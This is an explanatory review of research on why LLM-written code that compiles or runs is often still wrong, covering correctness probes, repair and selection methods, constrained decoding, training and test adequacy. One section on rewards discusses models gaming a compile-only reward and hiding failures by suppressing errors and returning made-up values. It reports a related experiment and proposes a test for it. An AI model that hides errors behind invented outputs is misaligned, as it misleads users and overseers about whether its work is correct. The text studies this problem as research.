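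Another variant ran the code but checked only for crashes, not whether the outputs satisfied any properties. It passed 65.4%, slightly less than the version that replaced execution with reasoning in text. The difference is about six problems and could be chance. Still, running the code helped GPT-4o little without some way to judge the result.

### Signals of correctness inside the model

A language model may compute information that does not appear in its written output. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can compare the hidden states for correct and incorrect programs and look for a direction, a combination of these numbers, that separates the two. They can then score new programs by how far their hidden states lie along that direction.

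Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tried this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama 7B. In the earlier example about odd numbers in even positions, the method ranked the right program above the wrong one, to which CodeLlama had assigned a higher probability. Their main test gave each model one correct program and three incorrect ones for the same task. On BigCodeBench, the method used hidden states to pick the correct program in 50% to 56% of cases, compared with 27.5% for random choice and 24% to 41% for prompting the model to state its confidence. Choosing the program with the highest average probability worked in only 5% to 6% of cases.

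This last figure is far below chance and suggests a problem with the test. The correct programs were the benchmark's own solutions, while the incorrect ones came from language models. Models may assign higher probability to text by other models, whether or not it is correct. A direction learned from these pairs could therefore partly detect who wrote a program.

When each model ranked ten of its own programs, which removed this difference in authorship, most of the advantage disappeared. With a direction learned from BigCodeBench, the top-ranked program was correct less often than a randomly chosen one for all four models. Directions learned from other tasks did better in some cases, and results on HumanEval were better for some models, but few comparisons were statistically significant.

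A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested 576 combinations of model, data and method and found that the signal depends heavily on how researchers extract it. The best method for BigCodeBench identified the correct program in 71% to 77% of cases using a direction learned from other BigCodeBench tasks. With a direction learned from a small set of artificial tasks, the rate fell to between 16% and 28%, close to chance.

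Another experiment used pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberate fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs accurately separated correct from faulty programs in similar pairs. It did not transfer to the benchmark's ordinary candidate programs, as a direction that represented correctness in general should have.

A model's hidden states contain some information about whether its code will be correct even before it writes any. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, would solve each of 444 contest problems. Given one problem that the model went on to solve and one that it failed, the prediction ranked them correctly 88% of the time. Prompt length alone gave 66%, and removing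 its effect from the hidden states lowered the 88% only to 84%. Since the model had not yet written a program, the signal may reflect how hard the problem is, which is useful to know but doesn't show which line of a program is wrong.

Other work suggests that signs of error are easier to find than signs of correctness. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Tahimic and Cheng found directions in 2025 that predicted errors but none that predicted correctness. The model itself might also be unable to use even a reliable signal. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that an external tool may recover an answer from a model's hidden states even if the rest of the model's computation cannot use that answer.

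These studies support only the claim that small models hold some information related to correctness that their output probabilities do not reflect. They do not show that a model knows its program is wrong and writes it anyway.

### Does running code overstate what a model can do?

The mistakes and causes above fit a general argument that the ability to write code that runs overstates competence:

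1. A correct program must run, but a program that runs need not be correct.
2. The rules for running are the same for every program in a language, so every program in a model's training data is an example of them.
3. The intended behaviour differs from task to task, so examples of other programs help less.
4. As models improve, the share of programs that run therefore approaches 100% first and stops distinguishing between models.

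A correct program must run, so the behavioural pass rate can never exceed the compile rate, and the compile rate can only overstate how often a model's code is right. But it can understate the model's competence, because a program that fails to compile may contain a sound solution. GPT-5's compile rate on the Cangjie function tasks was 7% without the grammar sheet, but with the sheet, it solved most of them. The sheet explains the language but not the tasks, so the 7% understated GPT-5's ability to solve them.

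Shared rules help a model only if it has seen enough programs that follow them. Most programs failed to compile in Cangjie and in CIRCT IR, the circuit format with few public examples. This agrees with the reasoning about practice but limits the conclusion to familiar languages. Some of what a program needs to run is also less widely shared than grammar. Once models had the grammar sheet, misused or invented library functions caused 35% of their failures in Cangjie, while foreign syntax caused 30%. Whether `second_largest` crashes on [7] depends on whether its author considered short lists, a requirement of the task rather than of Python.

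Some intended behaviour is also familiar to models, which have seen many sorting functions and bracket checkers. On HumanEval, SolidCoder passed between 95.7% and 98.2% of the tasks with its three models, so few programs could have run without doing what was intended. Models have difficulty with behaviour that is unfamiliar, or that differs in one detail from something familiar, as in the nested-bracket task.

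A more fundamental objection is that some languages let a programmer put the intended behaviour into the types, so that the compiler checks it. Rust does a little of this when it requires a program to handle a missing result. Languages designed for proofs go much further. There, the type of `second_largest` could require a proof that exactly one distinct value in the list is larger than the result. The faulty function would not compile, because no such proof exists for its result on [9, 9, 5]. A function that compiles with such a type is correct, at least according to that type.

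The fact that a program runs therefore overstates a model's competence more in some languages than in others. But somebody still has to write a type that describes the task, and a vague or mistaken type lets the wrong program through. The difficulty shifts from writing the program to writing the specification, which CodeSpecBench suggests models do worse.

Compile rates have saturated for some of the strongest models. In the study of GPU kernels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 compiled on practically every test, but 8% to 9% of their kernels' results still failed. In CycleBench, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 reached compile rates of 99.3% and 99.0% with the adapted LLM4PLC method, but their pass rates were 84.1% and 82.7%. Better compilation could add at most one percentage point to either pass rate.

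Below that level, the compile rate can still rank models well. For single attempts in CycleBench, the gap is similar for all eight models, and the compile rate and behavioural pass rate give the same ranking, apart from a tie between GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In AgentScript, however, Gemma-4 31B had the highest compile rate of the five models but came third on passes.

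## Whether making code run also makes it correct

Developers can get more programs to compile by requesting several and keeping one that builds, sending the compiler's error messages back to the model for repair, blocking invalid code as the model writes it, or training the model on how programs run. When one of these methods raises the compile rate C, the change in the behavioural pass rate B shows whether correctness also improved, and by how much.

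The yield is the number of points B gains for each point C gains:

yield = (change in B) / (change in C)

If newly compiled programs passed as often as those that compiled before, the yield would equal q, the share of compiled programs that pass. The gap changes by (change in C) × (1 − yield). A method that only repairs programs that failed to compile gains at most one pass per repaired program, so its yield can't exceed 1 and it can't narrow the gap. To narrow the gap, a method must also replace programs that compile but are wrong.

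### Five programs, one repair and a set of tests

CycleGen, which Chen and colleagues built for controller programs, works in four steps:

1. The model reads the task and writes up to six tests, each a series of inputs with predicted outputs.
2. In a separate conversation, without seeing the tests, the same model writes five programs.
3. The compiler checks each program. If it rejects one, the model gets a single chance to repair it, using the task, the code and the error messages.
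4. The software runs the surviving programs on the tests. It prefers programs that finish every test, then those that pass the most tests, then those with the fewest wrong outputs. The earliest program wins a tie.

Chen and colleagues also ran versions with steps missing to measure what each step contributes. Every version started from the same five programs, the first of which is the program from the single-attempt results.

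| Method | Compile rate | Behavioural pass rate | Gap (points) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 84.93% | 74.63% | 10.30 | 1,929 |
| First buildable of five | 92.23% | 79.94% | 12.29 | 9,740 |
| With compiler repair | 94.85% | 81.69% | 13.16 | 11,922 |
| With repair and self-written tests | 94.89% | 83.31% | 11.59 | 18,197 |

Each row covers 2,408 outcomes, from eight models on 301 tasks. Keeping the first program that compiled out of five attempts produced 176 more programs that compiled and 128 more that passed. This method returns the first program whenever it compiles, so nearly all the change comes from tasks on which the first attempt did not compile. About 73% of the newly compiled programs passed, compared with 88% of those that compiled in single attempts. The newly compiled programs were probably for longer tasks on average.

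Compiler repair produced a net gain of 63 programs that compiled and 42 that passed, or 0.67 additional passing programs for each additional one that compiled. The gains are net because a repaired program keeps its place in the order and can displace a later one that compiled without help. The gap between compiling and passing is widest at this stage, when the method has not yet used any evidence about how the programs behave.

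Choosing programs by the model's own tests raised the number that compiled by only one, but the number that passed by 39. It turned 49 failures into passes and ten passes into failures, and it narrowed the gap between the compile and pass rates by about one and a half percentage points. Using the tests without repair also raised the pass rate, from 79.94% to 81.02%, and left the compile rate unchanged.

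Repair helped more when tests were then used to choose among the programs. It added 64 programs that compiled and 55 that passed, or 0.86 additional passes per additional compiled program. Because repair left more programs to choose from, some of these passes probably came from choosing a better program for tasks that already had one that compiled.

The complete method used more than nine times as many tokens as a single attempt. Repair added the fewest tokens, about 2,200 per task, compared with 6,300 for the tests and 7,800 for the four extra programs. A single program with one chance of repair passed 78.53% of the time, almost four percentage points more than one without repair. Chen and colleagues developed CycleGen on the same benchmark, so its gains could be smaller on new tasks.

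### What the self-written tests miss

CycleGen still failed in 402 outcomes. In 327 of them, none of the five programs was correct. In six more, a program behaved correctly but did not keep the required inputs and outputs. In the other 69, a correct and usable program was available but CycleGen selected a different one, so better selection could prevent only about a sixth of the remaining failures.

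Fifteen of the 69 cases were ties. In 13 of these, the right program and the wrong one gave identical outputs on every test, so even perfect predictions could not have separated them without different test inputs. In 21 other cases, the wrong program passed more tests than the right one.

Chen and colleagues measured how well the tests detect faults by planting 50 small ones in reference programs, such as a changed comparison or an "and" swapped with an "or". Sets of tests that accepted the correct program rejected the faulty version in 99 of 135 cases. But only 43 of 192 attempts at writing tests produced a set that caught any planted fault, largely because many sets were unusable or also rejected the correct program.

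Writing eight programs instead of five used 39% more tokens and produced four fewer passes, although the groups of eight contained a correct program slightly more often.

### More programs that compile, but no more that work

The adapted LLM4PLC first plans the program's states and what should happen in each scan, then writes code from the plan and repairs it using compiler messages. It produced 135 more programs that compiled than single attempts did (90.53% against 84.93%), but five fewer that passed (74.42% against 74.63%).

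The original system also checks formal properties of the program's behaviour. Chen and colleagues left this check out because the published material did not include everything needed to run it. Their result therefore applies to planning and compiler repair without that check, not to the full original system.

The models also differed in ways the totals don't show. With the adapted LLM4PLC, Claude Sonnet 4's compile rate rose from 90.70% to 95.02% while its pass rate fell from 82.72% to 77.74%. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed fewer tasks, but GLM-5.2 and the two Qwen models passed more.

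CycleGen's first three steps mostly leave a program unchanged if it already builds. LLM4PLC writes a new program for every task, so it can fail tasks that a single attempt would have got right. The plan may have led some models to write incorrect code, or repair may have changed the behaviour of correct code to satisfy the compiler. Chen and colleagues did not test planning and repair separately. Repair alone seems less likely to be the cause, because it raised the pass rate in CycleGen, though CycleGen allows only one repair per program.

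Further repairs can break programs as well as fix them. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt SemaPLC, which checks behaviour as well as compilation, and ran it with GPT-4o. Allowing one repair after each failed check raised the pass rate from 31.89% to 45.85%. Allowing a second fixed three more programs but broke three others.

### Blocking invalid code as the model writes

A language model writes a program one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding checks each token before adding it to the program. If no valid program could begin with the text so far plus the new token, the software rejects the token and draws another.

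An ordinary compiler can't make this check, because it works only on complete programs. Checking an unfinished program against a grammar is fairly easy, but checking types is harder, because the software has to work out whether an unfinished expression could still end up with the right type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for much of TypeScript, a statically typed version of JavaScript.

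In one example, CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` holds a number but `parseInt` takes text. Without constraints, the model continues with `, 10)`, which follows the grammar but leaves the type error in place. The type checker searches for operations that could turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`, so it blocks the comma but allows a full stop. The model then writes `.toString()`.

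Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. They kept every program that compiled without help and used constrained decoding only to rewrite the rest. The figures below combine the six models, with rates calculated from each model's published results.

| | HumanEval: unconstrained | HumanEval: with types | MBPP: unconstrained | MBPP: with types |
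|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that did not compile | 292 of 3,816 | 94 | 248 of 2,304 | 117 |
| Compile rate | 92.3% | 97.5% | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Behavioural pass rate | 57.5% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 61.9% |

Type constraints removed about two-thirds of the compilation errors on HumanEval and just over half on MBPP. Checking only the grammar would have removed far fewer, since about 94% of the errors involved types. But the pass rate rose by less than two points on each benchmark. For each point gained in the compilation rate, the pass rate rose by about 0.36 points on HumanEval and 0.32 on MBPP, roughly half the share of compiled programs that passed without constraints. The difference between the compilation rate and the pass rate therefore grew, from about 35 points to 38 on HumanEval and from 29 to 33 on MBPP.

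Programs that compiled only with type constraints were much more likely to pass their tests if a stronger model wrote them. Of the 21 such programs by Qwen2.5 32B, 15 passed, as did 17 of 26 by Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, only about 15 of 99 passed. A strong model's compilation error is more often a slip in an otherwise sound solution, whereas a weak model's program would often have been wrong even if it had compiled.

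Mündler and colleagues also tested repair from compiler messages. They gave each model all 540 programs that had failed to compile, along with the error messages. Without type constraints, an average of 67% of the repaired HumanEval programs compiled, but only 34% passed the tests. For MBPP, the figures were 53% and 29%. So only a little over half of the programs that compiled after repair passed the tests. Adding type constraints during repair raised the pass rates to 41% for HumanEval and 37% for MBPP.

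### When the rules reject good programs

Constrained decoding can also make programs worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) used the same type checker and the same six models but constrained every program from the start. Each figure below is an average of ten runs on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1, at which models nearly always choose their most likely tokens.

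| Model | Compile: unconstrained | Compile: with types | Pass: unconstrained | Pass: with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.6% | 92.7% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3% | 94.6% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3% | 95.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 94.9% | 50.3% | 46.5% |

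All six models passed fewer tasks with the constraints, including CodeLlama, whose compile rate rose. Biagiola and colleagues explain this in terms of "alignment", the overlap between three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the constraints allow, and those that are valid in the target language. Constraints are sound if everything they allow is valid, and complete if they allow everything valid. The constraint checker for TypeScript is close to sound but incomplete. For example, it rejects calls to functions that appear later in the file, which TypeScript allows.

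Models often write code that calls a function before defining it. In one task, Gemma 2 2B had to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without constraints, it called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards. With constraints, the checker stopped it after `is`, because that function did not exist yet. The model instead completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is "not a number". The finished program had valid types but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it reached the time or length limit.

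Biagiola and colleagues found that the type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. They also found that, on 22% of tasks, averaged over the models and benchmarks, the models assigned significantly lower likelihoods to constrained programs than to unconstrained ones. Where both methods produced a correct program, Gemma's likelihoods were almost the same. These results support the explanation that the damage comes from pushing the model away from code it would normally write.

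Mündler and colleagues avoided most of this damage by keeping programs that had already compiled, so the two studies are compatible. Using constraints only to regenerate programs that failed to compile is safer than using them for every program.

Complete constraints can work well from the start. In a further experiment, models wrote 100 configuration files in TOML, a simple format for software settings. These files do not run, so an exact match with the reference stands in for correct behaviour. A complete TOML grammar raised Gemma 2 2B's share of valid files from 58.9% to 87.2% and its exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1%. The yield was 0.59 extra exact matches per extra valid file. Without constraints, 53% of valid files matched, so the newly valid files seem to have been no worse than the others. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point in exact matches, and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which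 made almost no syntax errors, gained nothing.

The researchers then made the grammar incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. Every setting could still appear in the file, as `foo= 1` instead of `foo = 1`. Qwen3-Coder-Next's exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time. Forbidding comments made no difference. The harm therefore depends more on how likely the model is to write what a rule forbids than on how much of the language the rule excludes.

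### Training models on how programs run

Sampling, repair and constrained decoding leave the model unchanged. Another approach is to teach it what happens when code runs. In *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization*, Di Menna, Traini and colleagues (2025) tried this with CodeT5+, a small model with 220 million parameters. The model had to rewrite slow C++ programs so that they ran faster but gave the same outputs.

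Before training the model on pairs of slow and fast programs, they trained it to predict one of four things from a program and an input: how often each line runs, which lines run at all, which branches the program takes, or the final values of its variables. For each of the four, they trained one version only on that prediction at this stage and another on filling in missing code as well. The baseline was trained only on the pairs of slow and fast programs.

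| Extra training | Compiled | Ran without crashing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 78.65% | 76.95% | 18.75% |
| Line counts | 81.25% | 78.65% | 12.36% |
| Line counts and missing code | 80.47% | 77.21% | 11.97% |
| Lines covered | 85.68% | 82.94% | 14.84% |
| Lines covered and missing code | 74.48% | 72.53% | 14.45% |
| Branches | 80.08% | 77.08% | 13.93% |
| Branches and missing code | 89.19% | 86.72% | 13.15% |
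| Variables | 85.03% | 82.29% | 15.49% |
| Variables and missing code | 85.68% | 80.99% | 14.97% |

Seven of the eight versions compiled and ran more often than the baseline, but all eight were correct less often. The most accurate version was correct in 15.49% of cases, compared with 18.75% for the baseline. The version that ran most often was correct in 13.15% of cases. So about 74% of its programs ran to the end but gave a wrong output for at least one test, compared with 58% for the baseline.

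The share of programs that were both correct and at least 10% faster also fell, from 7.68% for the baseline to between 5.60% and 7.55%. That makes it less likely that the loss came from more ambitious rewriting, which can change a program's behaviour, whereas copying preserves it. The extra training may instead have weakened something the model had learned earlier, though Di Menna and colleagues did not test this.

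Di Menna and colleagues also added information about execution to the slow program itself, and used a separate baseline because fewer programs were usable. Line counts raised the share of correct programs from 12.06% to 12.71%, but the other three kinds of information lowered it. They cite earlier work in which similar training improved program repair and the detection of security flaws, so their result does not rule out a benefit for other tasks or larger models.

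### Rewards and hidden errors

A stronger claim is that training can teach models to hide errors. If training rewards any code that runs, a program that suppresses an error and returns a made-up value gets the same reward as a correct one. For example, the early version of `second_largest` crashes on [7]. If it caught the error and returned 0, it would run on every list of whole numbers and earn the full reward, although the right answer for [7] is "nothing". Rewarding user acceptance could have a similar effect if users accept code that appears to work and discover the mistake later.

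In January 2026, Jamie Twiss wrote about silent failures of this kind in *IEEE Spectrum*, drawing on a small test. It would be hard to identify the cause even with a large test of finished models, because models differ in much more than their rewards. A controlled test requires training the same model with a known reward and comparing it before and after.

Biagiola and colleagues did something close to this while trying to improve constrained decoding. They trained two models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several programs for a task and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the type checker and 0 otherwise, whatever its outputs. The results below are for the models writing without constrained decoding.

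| Model and benchmark | Compile rate: before, after | Pass rate: before, after | Gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 91.8%, 97.9% | 35.7%, 32.8% | 56.1, 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 87.1%, 95.1% | 50.4%, 48.5% | 36.7, 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 98.1%, 98.6% | 82.3%, 82.0% | 15.8, 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 96.4%, 98.0% | 79.5%, 80.1% | 16.9, 17.9 |

The reward raised the compile rate and widened the gap in all four comparisons. Gemma's pass rate also fell, so after training it produced fewer correct programs as well as more incorrect ones that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward favouring programs with valid types but wrong behaviour. The larger model's pass rate hardly changed, perhaps because its compile rate was already close to 100%, leaving little to learn from the reward.

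This is evidence that rewarding only what a compiler can check may produce more programs that compile and then fail. It isn't evidence that the trained models hid failures, because nobody examined whether they suppressed errors or invented values. Some of the loss may also come from the incomplete type checker, which penalised valid programs too. The experiment did not reward programs for running or for user acceptance, so it is only indirect evidence about either part of the claim. The CodeT5+ results are another reason for caution, since its programs ran more often and were right less often without any reward for running.

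Comparisons between older and newer models do not suggest growing concealment either. In CycleBench, among programs that compiled, GPT-5.5's failed slightly less often than GPT-4o's. Even if GPT-5.5 hid nothing, a developer who switched to it from GPT-4o would still find that most of the remaining failures were silent, because so few were compilation errors.

A direct test would give models tasks that cannot succeed as written, such as reading a column that is missing from a table, and count how often they report the problem and how often they make up a value. Running this test on copies of one model, some rewarded for code that runs and others for code that passes hidden tests, would show whether the choice of reward changes these rates.

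## How tests and scoring change the measured gap

The behavioural pass rate depends on the tests as well as the programs. Tests that miss mistakes make it too high, and faulty scoring can make it too low. The compile rate can also be wrong, because the software that builds the programs has its own settings and bugs.

Suppose the compile rate C is right. Let m be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, counting only programs that compile, and let f be the share of correct programs that they reject. Then

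measured B = (1 − f) × B + m × (C − B)

measured gap = (1 − m) × (C − B) + f × B

If 90% of programs run (C) and 80% do what was intended (B), the true gap is 10 points. Tests that accept a fifth of the wrong programs that run shrink the measured gap to 8 points. Tests that catch every wrong program but also reject 5% of the correct ones widen it to 14. The 5% error rate changes the gap more than the 20% rate because there are eight correct programs for every wrong one that runs. As models improve, rejecting correct programs therefore distorts the gap more, and accepting wrong ones distorts it less.

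### More tests for the same programs

One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve the sorted order. The program still passed the original tests. In one of them, the common elements are 2, 3 and 4, which Python happens to store in order. When the common elements are 1, 6 and 8, the program returns 8, 1, 6.

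In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) caught this mistake with EvalPlus, their software for adding tests to existing benchmarks. They gave ChatGPT each reference solution and had it write about 30 test inputs. EvalPlus then made small random changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team wrote rules to exclude forbidden inputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

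The table shows the effect on four of the 26 models, each of which wrote one program per problem.

| Model | Pass rate, original tests | Pass rate, EvalPlus tests | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 |

Extra tests can't change whether a program compiles, so each model's gap widened by the number of points in the last column. Phind-CodeLlama also overtook ChatGPT in the ranking.

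The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues looked for small subsets that would work nearly as well as the full collection. GPT-4's pass rate was 86.0% on about 11 tests per problem chosen to run every branch of the reference solution, so these tests missed most of the newly found mistakes. Its pass rate was 78.7% on about 14 tests per problem chosen because wrong programs by other models had failed them.

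The work also uncovered faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One of them checks whether a date is valid, using this condition to reject bad days in the shorter months:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. None of the original tests exposed the fault. The team rewrote the reference solutions before using them to set the expected outputs for new inputs. Otherwise, some of the extra tests would have failed correct programs, such as one that accepts 31 December.

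Comparison with a reference program is now common in specialised benchmarks, partly because it makes new test inputs easy to add. Chen and colleagues point to VerilogEval, which compares simulated circuits with reference designs, and SolBench, which runs generated and original versions of smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) on automatically generated inputs. CycleBench has 61,424 scans in total, but its median task has a single scenario of 15 scans. A controller program whose mistake appears only after some other sequence of inputs will pass, so CycleBench may still understate the gap.

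### When to check the outputs

Even with the right inputs, a test can miss a mistake if it checks the outputs at the wrong time. Chen and colleagues measured this with the single-attempt programs from five of their models. Of 1,505 outcomes, 157 were programs that ran to the end but gave a wrong output in at least one scan. The researchers kept the programs, inputs and recorded outputs the same and changed only which scans they compared with the reference. They always checked the first and last scan of every scenario.

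| Scans checked | Failures missed, of 157 | Apparent pass rate | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.53% | 10.4 |
| Every second scan | 11 | 80.27% | 9.7 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 | 81.79% | 8.2 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 | 82.66% | 7.3 |
| Last scan only | 98 | 86.05% | 3.9 |

Checking only the last scan hides 62% of the failures and cuts the gap by more than half, although not one program has changed.

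The motion-sensor light described earlier, which responds one scan late, shows how an error can come and go.

| Scan | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detected | no | yes | yes | no |
| Light, reference program | off | on | on | on |
| Light, generated program | off | off | on | on |

The two programs disagree only in scan 7. A test that looks at scans 6, 8 and 9 finds nothing wrong.

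Most of the failures were similarly brief. In 144 of the 157, the outputs matched the reference again later in the same scenario, and in 115 they were never wrong for more than five scans in a row. The number of failures that sparse checking misses therefore depends heavily on luck. Checking every fifth scan misses 19 to 44 of them, depending on which scan is checked first.

CycleBench counts brief errors as failures whether or not they matter in practice. Nobody would notice a light that comes on a fraction of a second late, but the same delay might matter in a signal that stops a machine. Because CycleBench measures disagreement with the reference, its gap can be wider than the one a factory engineer would care about.

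### Good programs that fail

*Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) looked for correct programs that a benchmark had marked as failures. The study used 6,164 translations between C, C++, Java, Python and Go. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations failed at first. The team inspected 150 of these by hand, then checked for the same problems in the output of two other models.

The scoring software caused some faults. For example, many C programs need an extra option in the build command to use the mathematics library, and a generic command leaves it out. Time limits set for fast C++ programs also stopped correct Python translations before they finished.

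Explanations or formatting marks left in code cause syntax errors when it is compiled. They appeared in about 5% of Magicoder's code and under 1% of GPT-4o's. Some programs contained the right function but never called it, so they ran and printed nothing. For translations from Python to Java, a language model also had to convert the tests, and it introduced errors in roughly 5% to 10% of cases. That rate fell below 1% when the prompt specified the types of the values.

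These faults have different effects on the measured rates of an otherwise correct program:

| Fault | What happens | Compile rate | Behavioural pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing build option | The build fails | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Stray text in the code | The build fails | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Time limit too short | The test stops the program early | Unchanged | Falls | Widens |
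| Faulty test conversion | The program gives the right output, but the test expects another | Unchanged | Falls | Widens |
| No line to start the program | The program prints nothing | Unchanged | Falls | Widens |

A build fault in a program that would have failed its tests anyway lowers only the compile rate, which narrows the gap. A build fault that affects good and bad programs equally therefore narrows the gap overall, as an unselective compiler does.

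Not all of these count as false failures. A function that nothing calls may contain sound logic, but running the program gives no result. Rabbi and colleagues separate stray text, faulty test conversion and missing starting lines from faults in the scoring software. They describe the number of false failures as significant but give no overall share, so their results can't be used to correct a published pass rate.

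They also found real behavioural failures that look much the same in a results file as failures caused by bad tests. For example, `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python but −1 in Java, so a literal translation runs without error and returns a different number. Only someone who inspects the program can tell the two kinds of failure apart. An incomplete task description makes this harder, because a reasonable program can then fail a test that nobody could have predicted.

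### Build failures that the model did not cause

A security fix often changes a single function in a large project, and researchers often test that function on its own. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, examined how this affects the compile rate. They gave three small open models 203 vulnerable C and C++ functions to repair. Because the functions refer to types and other functions defined elsewhere, the checking software generated placeholder definitions for the missing names and retried compilation up to six times.

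Each model wrote 3,045 repairs, of which only 3.3% to 5.5% compiled. The researchers then sorted the failures by main cause.

| Main cause | Share of each model's failures |
|---|---|
| Missing parts of the project | 44–45% |
| Return type missing from the dataset's copy of the function | 15–19% |
| Checking software or compiler settings | 2–4% |
| Faulty code or no code from the model | 18–20% |
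| Other | 16–17% |

The first three causes make up about 64% of the failures, and none of them originates in the model. The share is almost the same for all three models, although the largest has nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. When a function in the dataset had lost its return type, the models usually copied the damaged first line, and the compiler rejected it.

Compiling the same repairs under the 1989 version of the C standard instead of a later one raised the largest model's compile rate from 3.32% to 8.90% and the smallest model's from 5.45% to 10.25%. The 1989 version allows a function to omit its return type, and later versions don't. Doubling the length limit for answers had less effect. On a subset of 70 functions, it reduced the share of the largest model's repairs that were cut short from 48% to 18%, but raised the model's compile rate only from 3.9% to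 4.7%.

The 64% may include unsound repairs, because a missing type can stop the compiler before it reaches a mistake by the model. If every one of those repairs had compiled in its original project, the largest model's compile rate would have risen from the published 3% to about 66%, which is the most that correcting this group of failures could achieve.

Nepal and colleagues ran no behavioural tests, so the gap is unknown, but it could not have exceeded 3.3 percentage points because the compile rate was only 3.3%. Compiling was also poor evidence that the code had been repaired. When a small model received compiler errors and tried again, its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but some of the newly accepted repairs had replaced the whole function with an empty placeholder.

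### Estimating errors without an oracle

Better tests and build settings still require somebody to know the right outputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that works without that knowledge in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They ask a model for two programs for the same task and run both on the same input. If the outputs differ and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong.

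Let P₁ and P₂ be two programs that the model writes independently, X a typical input, and Y the right output for X. The error E is the probability that a program gives a wrong output, and the incoherence I is the probability that the two programs disagree:

E = Pr[P₁(X) ≠ Y]

I = Pr[P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)]

If both programs are right, both outputs equal Y and the programs agree. A disagreement can therefore happen only when P₁ is wrong or P₂ is wrong. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and each program is wrong with probability E. So

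I ≤ E + E = 2E, and therefore E ≥ I / 2

A model asked for `second_largest` might sometimes write the correct version and sometimes the one that doesn't remove duplicates. The two versions disagree only on lists where the largest value repeats, which we assume are 20% of the inputs. If 30% of the model's programs are faulty, a random pair contains one of each version with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. The incoherence is 20% of that, or 8.4%, so the error must be at least half of that, or 4.2%. The table compares this bound with the actual error as the mistake becomes more common.

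| Faulty programs | Incoherence | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.4% | 4.2% | 6% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In this example, if a share p of the programs contains the same mistake, the bound is 1 − p times the actual error. The bound is therefore close to the actual error when the model makes the mistake only occasionally, but it falls to zero when the model makes the mistake every time, because all the programs then agree.

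The same argument applies to whole programs, which connects it to the pass rate. In the first row, 42% of pairs differ on at least one possible input, so at least 21% of the programs are wrong and B is at most 79%. Its actual value is 70%. If all the programs compile, the gap is at least 21 points.

Valentin and colleagues tested how many mistakes the method finds in practice. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and a checked version of MBPP. For each task, they generated 1,000 inputs and compared the outputs of randomly chosen pairs of programs. They used the reference solutions only afterwards, to find the tasks on which a model had made mistakes. On average, the programs disagreed on 66% of those tasks in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP.

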